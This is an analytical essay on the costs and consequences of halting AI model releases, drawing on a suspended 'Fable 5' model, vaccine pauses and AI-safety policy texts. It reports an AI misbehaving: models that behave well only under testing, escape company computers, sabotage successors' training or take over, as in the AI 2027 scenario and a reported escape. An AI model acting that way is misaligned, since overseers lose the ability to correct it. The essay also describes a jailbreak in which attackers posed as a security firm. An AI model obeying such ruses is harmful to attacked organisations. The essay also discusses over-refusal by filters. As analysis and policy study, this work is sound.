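If Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written, Americans would have kept both models while foreign colleagues on the same team lost them. Gloster warned that such a rule could slow repairs and push people into less visible workarounds. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, argues in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that some of the harm would fall on the United States. Attackers can enter American systems through a less protected partner abroad, such as a European bank.

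### Products built on the model

A utility can wait three weeks for a replacement if it uses the water model once a month to check its software, but not if it has connected the model to its alarms and stopped staffing the night shift. O'Brien and colleagues expect this problem to worsen as more people adopt a model and use it for more sensitive work. A shutdown then breaks customers' products and, in some industries, could lead to deaths. Customers and shareholders will press the developer not to act, and regulators may join them.

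This makes a danger discovered long after release especially expensive to deal with, because many products already depend on the model by then.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to arrange fallback systems for customers before an emergency. In one hypothetical case, people use a leaked model to defeat the filters on another company's model, which then gives out dangerous information, including a process for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping access for approved customers, but attackers could break into those accounts, so it cuts off everyone. It helps safety-critical customers first, moving them to less capable systems or to human operators.

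After the Fable 5 suspension, Gartner advised customers not to let their supplier choose the fallback. Anthropic automatically sent requests to its older models, but a weaker model may be good enough for one task and unacceptable for another. Gartner suggested pausing the tasks for which a weaker model is unacceptable, or returning them to people. Returning them works only if enough people still know how to do them.

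A fallback also has to be free of the problem that caused the halt. If a rival's model has the same fault, the government may withdraw both. An older model without the dangerous ability is a safer choice, though it will often do the job less well.

Contracts may not settle who pays for the interruption. Gartner notes that most companies signed their agreements with AI suppliers without anticipating that a government might suspend a model.

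### Stricter filters

The indirect downsides of stopping a deployment are harder to measure because people may change their behaviour for several reasons at once. The best-documented downside is stricter filtering, such as the classifier that blocked harmless coding requests more often after Anthropic restored Fable 5.

Even a small error rate can affect many legitimate users, because harmless requests far outnumber dangerous ones. If one request in 10,000 is malicious and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the others, it blocks about 100 harmless requests for each malicious one it could catch. Fable 5 users whose requests were wrongly flagged received an answer from an older model, which was less disruptive than a refusal.

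Anthropic had the filter on biology questions in place at launch, so the halt did not cause it. The company says the release would have come weeks or months later without it. But the filter illustrates what researchers can lose. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and a filter may fail to distinguish such work from an attempt to make a poison.

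Some experts feared that developers would go further and remove abilities that defenders rely on. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos says the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". So far, developers have not responded that way. OpenAI kept these abilities in GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic kept them in its Mythos models, but both companies restricted their use. The burden therefore probably falls most on people who have trouble passing a vetting process, such as independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software.

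### Customers who look elsewhere

Customers who see a product disappear overnight may choose a supplier whose products seem less likely to disappear. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the order would discourage people from relying on American companies, and he feared that Chinese developers would capture the market. Swire compared the order with the tight US export controls of the early 1990s, which treated encryption products as munitions. Companies had to deal with one set of rules at home and another abroad until the government loosened many of the controls later in the decade.

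In August, Willison (2026) linked the Fable 5 case to an open letter supporting open-weight models. The letter argued that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". A customer who has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever happens to the supplier.

These are predictions and arguments, not evidence of lost sales. Jordan Rae Kelly, a former White House cyber official now at the consulting firm FTI, expected companies to keep seeking as much access to the models as they could get. A later rise in use of Chinese models would not by itself show that the halt had driven customers away, because customers also choose those models for their price.

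Customers who stay may still pay to keep a second supplier ready. That expense is a cost of the halt, but having a backup also makes the next halt less damaging.

Some of the damage to trust comes from how a halt happens. CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls in the George W. Bush administration, welcomed the end of the Fable 5 restrictions but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies would focus on pleasing regulators instead of customers. Published criteria for a halt would reduce both problems, since a company could judge in advance whether its product might be halted.

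### Flaws that nobody reports

The Fable 5 suspension began with a report from Amazon's researchers. A researcher who finds the next flaw may keep quiet for fear that reporting it will take a useful product away from millions of people. Developers may also become less willing to let outsiders look for flaws. A halt meant to make models safer could therefore leave more of their flaws undiscovered.

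An anonymous legal expert told Bloomberg Government that voluntary testing by the government was at risk. A developer has little reason to cooperate if it thinks the government misreads test results and acts drastically on them. Experts who speak up may also suffer for it. According to Axios, the administration called the outside researcher who had assessed Amazon's finding for Anthropic a "radical Democrat".

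Anthropic itself did the opposite afterward. It promised the government closer cooperation and opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. But Anthropic was negotiating the return of its best models and had a strong reason to cooperate, so its promises are weak evidence of what other developers would do. Comparing the number and seriousness of the flaws that outside researchers reported before and after June would be better evidence.

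The effect also depends on what usually follows a report. If most reports lead to a quiet repair, researchers have little reason to withhold them. The government's planned clearinghouse for software flaws, which Axios expected to handle jailbreaks too, could help if it gives developers time to repair a flaw before officials consider a recall.

### Warnings that lose credit

If people hear repeated warnings of catastrophe and nothing happens, they may ignore a later warning that turns out to be right. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who opposed the June order, still criticised some of the open letter's signers for playing down AI models' hacking skills, which they had earlier presented as a threat. A reader who hears in April that a model endangers power grids, and in June that its successor only does routine software repair, may reasonably trust the experts less.

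There is little evidence so far that this has weakened the response to AI risks. OpenAI warned in 2019 that GPT-2 could be misused, and no strong evidence of misuse followed, but companies and governments still acted on warnings in 2026. They may have acted because the newer dangers were easier to demonstrate, in which case what happened after the GPT-2 warning mattered little.

### When regulators paused a vaccine

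Medicine has better data on how a pause affects trust. On 13 April 2021, US health agencies paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine to investigate six cases of rare blood clots, and they allowed its use again ten days later.

Trust in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell sharply after the pause. SurveyMonkey's *Demand for J&J vaccine plummets, but vaccine confidence holds mostly steady* reports that 47% of unvaccinated adults who wanted a vaccine were willing to take it the day before the pause, and 19% afterward. The survey found no large change in people's willingness to take other vaccines.

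Researchers disagree about whether the pause reduced vaccination overall. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) pooled two online surveys with 56,193 unvaccinated respondents and tracked the share who were hesitant, meaning they wanted to wait or did not intend to get vaccinated. This share rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. Among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, hesitancy was falling before the pause, rose during it and levelled off afterward. The paper concluded that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination.

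The share of unvaccinated people who are hesitant is hard to interpret because willing people leave the group when they get vaccinated. Suppose 60 of 100 unvaccinated people are hesitant. If 20 of the willing ones get vaccinated, 60 of the remaining 80 are hesitant, so the share rises from 60% to 75% although nobody has changed their mind. When the share stops rising, hesitant people may be becoming willing, or fewer willing people may be getting vaccinated, which would count against the pause.

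*Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (Kohler, 2022), a Stanford honours thesis, uses weekly vaccination counts and estimates much greater harm from the pause. It adapts models of how new technologies spread to predict how many Americans would have been vaccinated without the pause. Kohler estimates that the pause prevented 1.2 million first doses a week, so 11 million fewer people had received a vaccine by mid-June. This could have caused as many as 500 additional deaths from COVID-19 over nine weeks, far more than the blood clots the pause averted would have caused.

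The estimate depends on how accurately Kohler's model predicts what would have happened without the pause. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* (2021) found no evidence that the pause affected people's intentions to get vaccinated. It attributes the slowdown to the fact that most of the people eager for a vaccine had already had one. If Kohler's model does not fully account for this, its estimate of the pause's effect includes a decline that would have happened anyway.

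In March 2021, many European countries stopped using the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine for about a week, also over blood clots. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared how uptake changed over 15 weeks in 19 countries that paused and nine that did not, adjusting for differences in vaccine supply. The pause was associated with a fall of about half a percentage point in the share of adults who had a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine, but chance could easily explain this (p = 0.86).

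But that p-value implies a margin of error of about six percentage points. Kohler's 11 million people are about 4% of American adults, so the European study could have missed an effect of that size. News of the pause also reached people in the nine other countries, which may have hidden part of the pause's effect.

Opinion poll results were also mixed. PolitiFact found some polls showing steady or greater interest in vaccination after the Johnson & Johnson pause, and another showing growing concern about side effects. In a survey of 557 unvaccinated adults, summarised by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 48% said the pause had reduced their confidence in vaccine safety. After reading official material that mentioned "a small number of reports" of clots, 58% guessed that there had been 100 or more cases.

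Stating the number, six, might have prevented some of that alarm. The order against Fable 5 gave its users even less information, because the government did not publish its evidence. The vaccine studies are compatible with a wider effect on trust ranging from no harm to several percent fewer people vaccinated. The drop in demand for the paused product is much clearer, and a developer should expect some customers not to return after a halt.

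### Japan's closed reactors

A longer halt can kill people even without any loss of trust. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the consequences in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019).

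Prices rose by up to 38% in some regions and much less in others, partly because some regions had relied more on nuclear power. The economists used these differences to estimate how much electricity use fell as prices rose, and how many more people died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, home to 28% of Japan's population. The same rate nationwide would mean roughly 4,500 deaths.

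Neidell and colleagues conclude that the higher electricity prices killed more people than the accident did. But closing the other reactors could not undo the accident, so the deaths the closures caused should be compared with the deaths they prevented by making another accident less likely. Nobody can observe how many deaths they prevented. The estimate also depends on separating the effect of prices from that of the Japanese government's appeals to save electricity, which came at the same time. Deaths from air pollution, caused by burning more fossil fuel, would add to the toll.

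The victims could not have known that the closures were harming them. A statistical study can estimate how many people died because electricity was expensive, but it can't identify which of the winter's deaths had that cause. No halt of an AI model has yet lasted for years or taken away anything as basic as heating. If hospitals came to depend on a model as households depend on electricity, a long halt could do similar harm, and it would be just as hard to trace.

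### How often are alarms false?

These examples could suggest that regulators often do great harm over dangers that turn out to be imaginary. Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner tested that idea in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases in which somebody had accused regulators of acting on a false alarm. Of the 88 cases they found, they accepted only four as genuine:

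- the response to southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease
- the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin
- restrictions on irradiated food, as far as consumers' health is concerned

In many of the other cases, the danger had proved real or scientists had not yet settled the question. In some, regulators had never acted on the alarm. Hansen and colleagues concluded that fear of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution.

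Their review is good evidence against the people who made those 88 accusations, but four in 88 is not the error rate of precautions in general. The list leaves out needless restrictions that nobody complained about in print, and the unsettled cases may include more false alarms. The result also depends on their judgement in disputed cases. Tickner had taken part in the Wingspread meeting that produced the strong precautionary principle, so it would be useful for someone with no stake in the debate to repeat the classification.

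A precaution against a real danger can still do more harm than good. Hansen and colleagues put trade-offs between risks in a separate category from false alarms. Japan's reactor closures would therefore not count as a false alarm, even if they killed thousands of people and prevented no accident, because nuclear accidents are a real danger. The Fable 5 suspension would probably count as unsettled for now, since the two sides still dispute what Amazon's technique could do.

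### The lives that superintelligence might save

The largest estimated losses from stopping concern AI that nobody has built yet. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. He supposes that it could cure diseases and slow or stop ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, so a delay could lead to many deaths that superintelligence would have prevented. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

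His simplest calculation considers only life expectancy. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, but would live another 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy young adult's. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy if its chance of killing everyone is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

Bostrom does not recommend accepting such a risk. His fuller models include safety research, which reduces the danger over time and so makes waiting more attractive. In a simple version of that trade-off, about 0.75% of the people now alive die each year, so if the risk of catastrophe is fairly low, a year's wait helps the average living person only if it reduces that risk by at least about 0.75 percentage points. The models also allow for people valuing an additional century less than the next ten years, which makes the best course more cautious.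 Under many of his assumptions, that course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Someone who wants to delay one dangerous release could agree with all of this.

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Anyone who also gives weight to future generations will accept only a much lower risk of extinction. Even among the living, his argument favours people who are old or ill, because a healthy 20-year-old can wait longer for a cure. Bostrom acknowledges this difference, and accepts that waiting 50 years might be better if other medical advances were about to slow ageing by 90%. Critics object that he never estimates how likely such advances are, although they could change his answer considerably.

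Some people also dispute whether delay harms anyone. One could compare a government that blocks a cure to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. Others argue that the disease kills the patients, and that patients have no right to a discovery nobody has made yet. The answer affects who deserves blame, but patients lose the same years of life either way, and an account of the losses from a halt should include those years.

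Delaying one release causes very little of this harm. If the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 had delayed superintelligence by 19 days, and superintelligence would have prevented every death from its first day, the suspension would have led to about 3.2 million deaths. Neither assumption is plausible. The order applied to two models. Anthropic could keep training others, although its foreign employees could not use those two, and other developers could continue as before.

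If the suspension delayed superintelligence by 1% of the suspension's length, the delay would be less than five hours and the death toll about 32,000, still assuming that superintelligence ends all deaths at once. If another company was going to reach superintelligence first and the suspension didn't slow it down, the toll would be zero. OpenAI planned to keep using the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra for research, so cancelling the public release may not have delayed superintelligence at all. Any estimate of the lives lost requires multiplying an enormous number by an unknown fraction, because nobody has measured how much halting one model slows the field.

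## Can stopping one release leave the danger unchanged or make it worse?

Attackers who lose one model can switch to the next best one, so a halt prevents only the extra harm the first one makes possible. Suppose attackers would break into ten utilities a month with the water model and eight with its closest rival. Withdrawing the water model then spares two utilities a month. If a competitor releases an equally good model after three months, the halt will have spared six utilities, and the danger will return to its original level.

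In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) applies this reasoning to the June order, which took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline but left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the market. In an earlier AISI test, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and Mythos Preview had completed it more often. Cody concludes that the order did little for national security because the same broad capability remained available, while American defenders lost one of their best tools.

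How well GPT-5.5 could replace the better model depends on the target. If attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, seven attempts with GPT-5.5 give slightly better than even odds of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%), so an attacker loses little by switching. But a company that notices a failed break-in and responds may leave an attacker only one or two attempts, which makes a model that succeeds more often a significant advantage.

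Displacement can also increase the danger if it moves attackers to a model that nobody monitors. Cody describes a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 companies and government bodies, and Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state backed them. The hackers got past the safeguards by posing as a security firm doing authorised tests. Because they worked through Anthropic's own product, the company had records from which it could estimate that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. A developer has no such records when attackers run a downloaded model on their own machines.

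### When a halt still removes danger

Displacement matters much less when the halted model has no close substitute. Mythos Preview seems to have had none in April 2026, judging by how much better it was than its predecessor at attacking Firefox. In June, the government and Anthropic disputed whether Amazon's technique for Fable 5 unlocked anything comparable.

A halt can also help if rivals are certain to catch up but need time. Outsiders published a copy of the full GPT-2 six months after OpenAI announced the model, and about five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GPT-6 Astra. Such a delay prevents any attacks the model would have made possible in the meantime. If the fear is of a single catastrophe, the delay postpones the danger but doesn't reduce it unless somebody uses the time to do so.

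The claim that someone else will release the same thing anyway is a prediction, and often a vague one. Checking it requires the name of the rival, a likely date and some idea of the rival's safeguards. Anthropic predicted that others would soon match Mythos Preview, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI built a very capable hacking model within months, but it also limited the release at first. A replacement may be safer or more dangerous than the halted model, and a company that makes this claim should say which it expects.

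The prediction can also be true of each company and false of all of them together. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and each will release its own if either of the others does. Each can say truthfully that withholding its model alone would change nothing, yet the three together could keep the capability off the market. (Whether a company may take part because others would take its place is a separate moral question.)

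Governments have tried to make such restraint collective. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 41 countries, added controls on hacking software. According to Cody, the definitions were so vague that they also covered legitimate security testing, and the US Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule after researchers and industry protested. Cody thinks controls work better on chipmaking machines, which are heavy and come from a few manufacturers, than on a model, which is a file that anyone can send in seconds. This argument is good for published or stolen weights but weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers. Anthropic, for example, took two models offline within hours.

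*People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, proposes shared safety standards for leading developers. At each agreed level of capability, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post, OpenAI's reason is the risk that a company holding back alone will lose ground to competitors. The proposal does not yet set the levels or define how a developer would pass. Until companies agree on both, each still has to decide what to do when a rival goes ahead.

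### What the companies promise if rivals go ahead

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "high" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model at the "critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, contains an exception for competition. If another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It attaches four conditions:

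- It would first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had actually changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than those of the rival.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The reasoning behind the clause is that a second dangerous model adds less risk once people can already use the first. The condition about overall risk guards against the obvious abuse, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met it. A small increase in risk that seems harmless beside one rival's release also makes the next small increase easier to justify.

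In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted its models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The rewrite could change the clause, but OpenAI still referred readers to the April 2025 version when it rated Astra "critical" on 1 September.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training a model that reached certain capabilities unless it could be sure the model would be safe. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went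 on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

Under Anthropic's policy, whether the company promises to delay at all depends on its position relative to its competitors. The policy has no clause like the one that lets OpenAI adjust a requirement after a rival's release.

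| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | It will match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it can |
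| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match the protection, but will not necessarily delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

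The promises to delay leave a large gap. Neither applies if Anthropic and a rival with weak protections are both close to a highly capable model, because Anthropic is then not clearly in the lead and not every competitor has strong safety measures. The pressure to release is greatest in this situation. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the promises do not cover, which leaves the decision to the company.

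The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an excuse without saying so publicly. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it, the company must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to get governments to regulate. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

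### A withheld model still works inside the company

Competitor clauses cover what other companies do during a halt, but the company that halts its own release also keeps working, often with the model it has withheld. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay published on a blog of the AI Futures Project, argues that this can make a delay harmful. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might escape human control. The essay is mainly about the danger that an AI takes over the world, either for aims that no human has or on behalf of one person or a small group.

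It describes a cycle that could lead to either outcome:

1. A company uses a new model internally. The public has no access, but the model can do AI research by itself.
2. The model helps the company build a more capable successor.
3. The company releases the successor. If the successor wants to take over and can, it does. Otherwise the company uses it to build the next model, and the cycle repeats.

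Stopping a public release may not prevent a disaster if the model that did the research has already shaped its successor's aims. In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor, Agent-5, that is misaligned, meaning its aims conflict with what people want. By December of that year, the company and the government defer to Agent-5. After a public release, one of Agent-5's descendants kills humanity in 2030, long after the last good opportunity to intervene.

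The essay gives several reasons to doubt that even a careful company could test a successor capable of taking over and never release it. The AI might behave well during tests because it knows what the testers want to see. It might outmanoeuvre people in the political struggle over its release. It would also be so useful that competition between companies or countries would create strong pressure to deploy it. Even if the company didn't release it, the AI might escape from the company's computers, or thieves might take its weights and release it themselves.

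In this account, delay also does harm by widening the gap between the models a company has internally and those the public can use. The public, researchers and most officials see only older models and cannot prepare for what the company already has. The company and whoever it chooses to share the model with gain power over everyone else. People outside also go without tools that could help them understand events, coordinate with one another and do safety research.

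Anthropic began using a version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later. The public got a model of the same class on 9 June, 15 weeks after internal use began. If a model of this kind doubled the speed of a company's research, the company would make 30 weeks' worth of ordinary progress in that time. The essay, written before Fable 5 returned from its suspension, argues that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it, because a model at that level did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

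#### What the essay concedes

The essay accepts that delay probably reduces the risk of misuse in the near term. Over the next one to five years the effect is less clear, because gradual releases teach people what the risks are and let more defenders prepare. In the longer run, the essay considers delay likely, though not certain, to be harmful. It argues that if most of the misuse risk comes from new technologies that future superintelligences develop, specific defences against biological or cyber attacks matter less than how well society has handled the rise of advanced AI overall.

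Its author regards the effect on rivals as "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release. Other developers can use a released model to automate their own research, or train their models on its outputs. That speeds up the whole field and shrinks the lead that the top developer might otherwise have used to work on safety. The author guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this, and notes that a developer could block requests for help with frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do.

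The author tentatively concludes that a company should not delay public deployment unless it also slows development and internal deployment. In a footnote, the author goes further and proposes that companies release any model nearly or fully capable of automating AI research before using it for that research themselves. The author accepts that delaying a release could be worthwhile as a first step towards delaying internal use, but wants people with that aim to say so.

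#### How strong is the argument?

The essay makes a stronger case that a halt may leave the risk of a takeover unchanged than that it would increase the risk. Releasing Mythos Preview in February would not have stopped Anthropic from using it for research or changed the aims of any successor. A commenter on the essay drew the natural conclusion that this is a reason to delay development and internal deployment rather than to release the model.

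Halting a release could make a takeover more likely only if people outside the company would have done something useful with the model, or with what they learned from it. Outsiders sometimes do, as when Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's classifiers despite the long testing before its release. But the public also learned a great deal from the break-in at Hugging Face, which partly involved a model that OpenAI never released. A company can publish incident reports and test results without giving everyone the model, but it then decides what to publish, whereas anyone can try a released model.

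Sterri and Skjelbred observe in *Automation and Its Discontents* that developers need products to persuade investors to fund the next round of research. A company that cannot sell its best model may therefore have to slow its research, which would make the internal model less dangerous than feared in the essay. A 19-day suspension would hardly slow research, but a ban lasting years might. Sterri and Skjelbred still doubt that a ban on deployment would stop research, since patient investors could wait for the ban to end. Companies would then release much stronger models all at once, giving people no chance to adapt to the versions in between.

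Another concern in the essay is that laws attaching duties to public release, such as California's requirement that large developers publish a risk assessment before deploying a frontier model, may give companies a reason to keep a risky model to themselves. A rule that also covered internal deployment would not give them that reason, and most of the legal texts that Stix and colleagues reviewed could be read to cover it.

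### A head start for defenders

People who favour a delay usually worry about misuse, the risk on which the essay concedes most. They want defenders to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls the present "a defender's window", when AI can give defenders a meaningful but perhaps temporary advantage. The company urges governments to give defenders advanced AI and to deal with old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance. OpenAI sells the tools it recommends, but Project Glasswing's results support the idea that defenders can find thousands of real flaws through a limited release.

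The value of the head start depends on how fast people repair the flaws the model finds. Suppose the country's pump controllers contain 1,000 serious flaws, and engineers can repair 30 a week. After an eight-week halt, they will have repaired 240, leaving 760. Twice as many engineers could repair 240 in four weeks. When repair is the bottleneck, as it was for the open-source maintainers in May, paying for more repairs may therefore protect people better than extending the halt.

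An attacker needs only one way in, so repairing a random quarter of the flaws may protect nobody. The head start helps more if engineers can pick out the flaws that matter most. If only 50 of the 1,000 would let an outsider stop the pumps, the engineers can repair all 50 in under two weeks. Utilities then have to install the repairs, and any that delay become easier targets than before, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was.

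The strategy suits software better than biology, because nobody can patch the human body in two weeks. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that attackers probably have a larger advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity. It adds that refusing dangerous biology requests harms defenders less than refusing cybersecurity requests, because fixing a software flaw takes much the same help as exploiting it. A developer worried about biological weapons may therefore do better to release a model with a strong filter than to withhold the whole model for a few months.

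A head start for some defenders also leaves out many others. Glasswing reached only a tiny fraction of those who, by Anthropic's estimate, needed such tools. Admitting more of them would narrow that gap, but each new account gives attackers another way to reach the model, as the unauthorised access in April showed.

In principle, a developer could make the head start permanent by always keeping its public models some distance behind those it gives to defenders. The essay says this may be the best way to reduce misuse, but argues that it would take discipline and be very expensive. It would also leave society badly prepared for a large jump in the abilities of public models, which could happen if the developer gave up the strategy or a rival released something much stronger.

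### When the model itself is hard to control

Giving a model to defenders first helps only if the model does what they ask. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell, and these stronger models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders expected to solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether future frontier models should be kept internal permanently.

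OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The employees' fears do not measure the danger, but the employees have seen models that outsiders cannot test.

The essay warns against keeping such a model permanently in-house. Anthropic concedes much of the essay's case in its reply and in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy discusses AI systems that could sabotage their users' work in ways that make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside major AI companies, where a model could manipulate how its successors are trained and the evidence used to judge their safety. Halting only the public release does not address this danger.

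In August 2026 OpenAI halted some of its internal work. It paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results) meant to prepare models for deployment, and put its largest training run on hold. Constantin reports that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped during the Hugging Face tests, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires classifiers that check every token, or fragment of text, during reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The classifiers are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and they add about 20% to the computing required.

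The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The decision would then come much earlier than the release. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

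These measures are closer to what the essay recommends than cancelling a public release is. They also weaken the company's competitive position more, since a developer that pauses training gives up part of its lead, while one that only withholds a product can keep improving it. Outsiders can see whether a product is on sale, but they have to rely on the company or an evaluator with access to learn whether internal work has stopped.

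### Could preventing a small accident permit a larger one?

An argument by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, suggests that even a halt that works as intended can do harm. In their example, a rock climber who is certain to fall is four feet above the ground and asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she will climb higher before she falls, and may die instead of breaking a few bones, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

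They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

- A serious AI failure will occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse one should expect things to be.
- With safety measures, one should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails than without them.
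- People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present the argument as a puzzle and challenge anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

The three philosophers doubt the optimistic view that safety might improve faster than the danger grows, so that no failure ever happens. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, they argue, which limits how reliable it can become. Near-perfect safety also gets harder and harder to achieve because it demands increasing precision, which causing damage does not. They think efforts to contain the damage from a failure would run into the same limits, and might also delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.

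Applied to a single deployment, the argument would be that withdrawing the water model prevents a survivable attack on one city, but people then keep building stronger models until one causes a much larger disaster. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the climber example poorly fits the main measure safety advocates call for, which is to pause or halt AI, because a pause keeps the climber near the ground. This objection works only if the halt stops the development of stronger models. If the company withdraws the model from the public but keeps training its successor, the halt is more like the chalk than the pause.

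The climber example also assumes that a small accident stops the climb. A climber who breaks her ankle at four feet does stop, at least for that day, but AI developers might continue after a small disaster, and the world would then suffer both the small one and the large one. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss a similar objection through a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If nothing can save the town or the city, you should still save the village, even though the first attack will then be larger. They reply that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself.

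That reply depends on people learning from the small disaster. Yet the three philosophers argue, in response to critics who expect society to learn from failures, that institutions are slow to apply lessons. If they are right, a small accident offers little protection against a large one, and there is less reason to permit the small one.

#### What makes an accident a useful warning

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, argues that preventing accidents may lower the chance of a ban on research into more capable AI. An accident can prevent a later catastrophe only if people are still able to respond, recognise what caused it, and then act in a way that reduces the danger. In a reply to the paper, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents will meet these conditions.

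Sterri and Skjelbred expect that if an AI system kills a few people, companies that profit from AI will describe the event as a technical fault they can fix. An accident that nearly ends civilisation would be impossible to dismiss, but it might come too late for anyone to regain control. They think a bigger problem is that no warning may come at all. A misaligned AI could behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed, and in that case, preventing or permitting small accidents would make no difference.

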